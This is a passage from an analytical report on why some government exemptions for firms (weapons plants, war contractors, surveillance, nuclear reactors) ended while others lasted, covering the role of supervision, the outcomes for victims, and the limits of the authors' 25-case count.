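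Officials claimed to need the firms in nearly every case, so the claim can't explain why some exemptions ended and others didn't. Real dependence on the firms might explain it, but dependence is hard to measure, especially when the firm supplies the evidence. AT&T fits this explanation worst, because the government broke it up over the defense secretary's objections.

### Which exemptions came with a supervisor

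Exemptions have generally lasted when they left a regulator or court in charge of the activity, as with reactors, encryption exports and section 702 surveillance. The weapons plants, the contractors in Iraq and the tanker lease had much weaker outside checks, and all three lost their exemptions within eight years. The nuclear cases suggest one reason, which is that politicians can tighten existing supervision instead of ending the exemption.

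"Other transaction" agreements don't fit the pattern, because they have lasted since 1989 and grown enormously even though the Pentagon can't say how well they work. The effect of supervision is also hard to separate from the effect of who granted the exemption, because Congress attaches supervision more often than presidents do. Twenty-five exemptions are too few to tell reliably which matters more.

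Supervisors have also tended to ask narrow questions. The surveillance court checked whether the NSA followed its rules, and the Pentagon's auditors look at individual agreements. Outsiders usually raised the larger question of whether the arrangement was justified or even legal. Environmental groups raised it for the weapons plants, journalists and a leaker for telephone surveillance, and a Senate subcommittee for the oil clearance, twenty years later.

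Industries that lost their exemptions often came under closer supervision than before, including satellite makers, the weapons plants and companies in voluntary agreements.

Such gains last if they create an institution, judging by Eric Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk*, which follows six reforms made on behalf of the general public, including the 1990s changes to government purchasing. According to *How to sustain reforms* (Kelman 2008), the book's main finding is that reforms survive best when they change institutions or the way policy gets made. The weapons plants now have a permanent board and state permits, and outside inspection has continued for decades. The Army's 2005 retreat on Future Combat Systems changed one contract but created nothing to prevent another like it. Patashnik told the Niskanen Center that "the political battle doesn't end when laws are enacted". It also continues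 after an exemption ends, as it did for the satellite makers, who regained most of theirs.

### An exemption can end without helping its victims

People harmed under an exemption often gain nothing when it ends. Iraq gained jurisdiction over contractors in 2009, but not over the earlier killings at Nisour Square. The Supreme Court rejected battlefield immunity in April 2026, but four months later the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs lost their verdict on other grounds. Rocky Flats neighbors did collect, 26 years after they sued, and the government paid under its indemnity.

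Some victims, such as the families who evacuated from Three Mile Island and sick workers from the weapons plants, have received money while the exemption stayed in place.

Whether victims can pursue claims over past conduct depends partly on who ends the exemption. A court ruling normally applies to lawsuits still in progress, which is why Winston Hencely can now pursue his claim over the Bagram bombing. Repeals and international agreements usually apply only to later conduct. A temporary pause is the form of relief least harmful to victims in this respect, since it can preserve old claims. General Electric, for example, was convicted after its wartime reprieve ended.

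### What the count leaves out

All but two of these exemptions are American, and the list includes only exemptions that somebody has written about. Scandals and Supreme Court cases attract writers, so the list probably contains too many exemptions that ended or involved a scandal. If there were another 25 exemptions that nobody had noticed or reversed, the share that ended completely would fall from 36% to 18%.

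Secret exemptions are the most obvious gap. A list drawn up in 1974 would have missed the promises that telegraph companies received in the 1940s, and this one would miss any current permissions to keep secret work out of company accounts.

Hindsight is also a problem, because anyone who knows that an exemption ended can usually find an earlier scandal. The 25 cases aren't really independent either, since one senator pursued both Boeing deals and several rows depend on the same few Supreme Court justices.

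The table also includes only relief that firms obtained. It omits refusals, such as when Congress declined in 2013 to extend the SAFETY Act to cyberattacks. The count can therefore suggest how long exemptions last once granted, but not how often governments refuse them.
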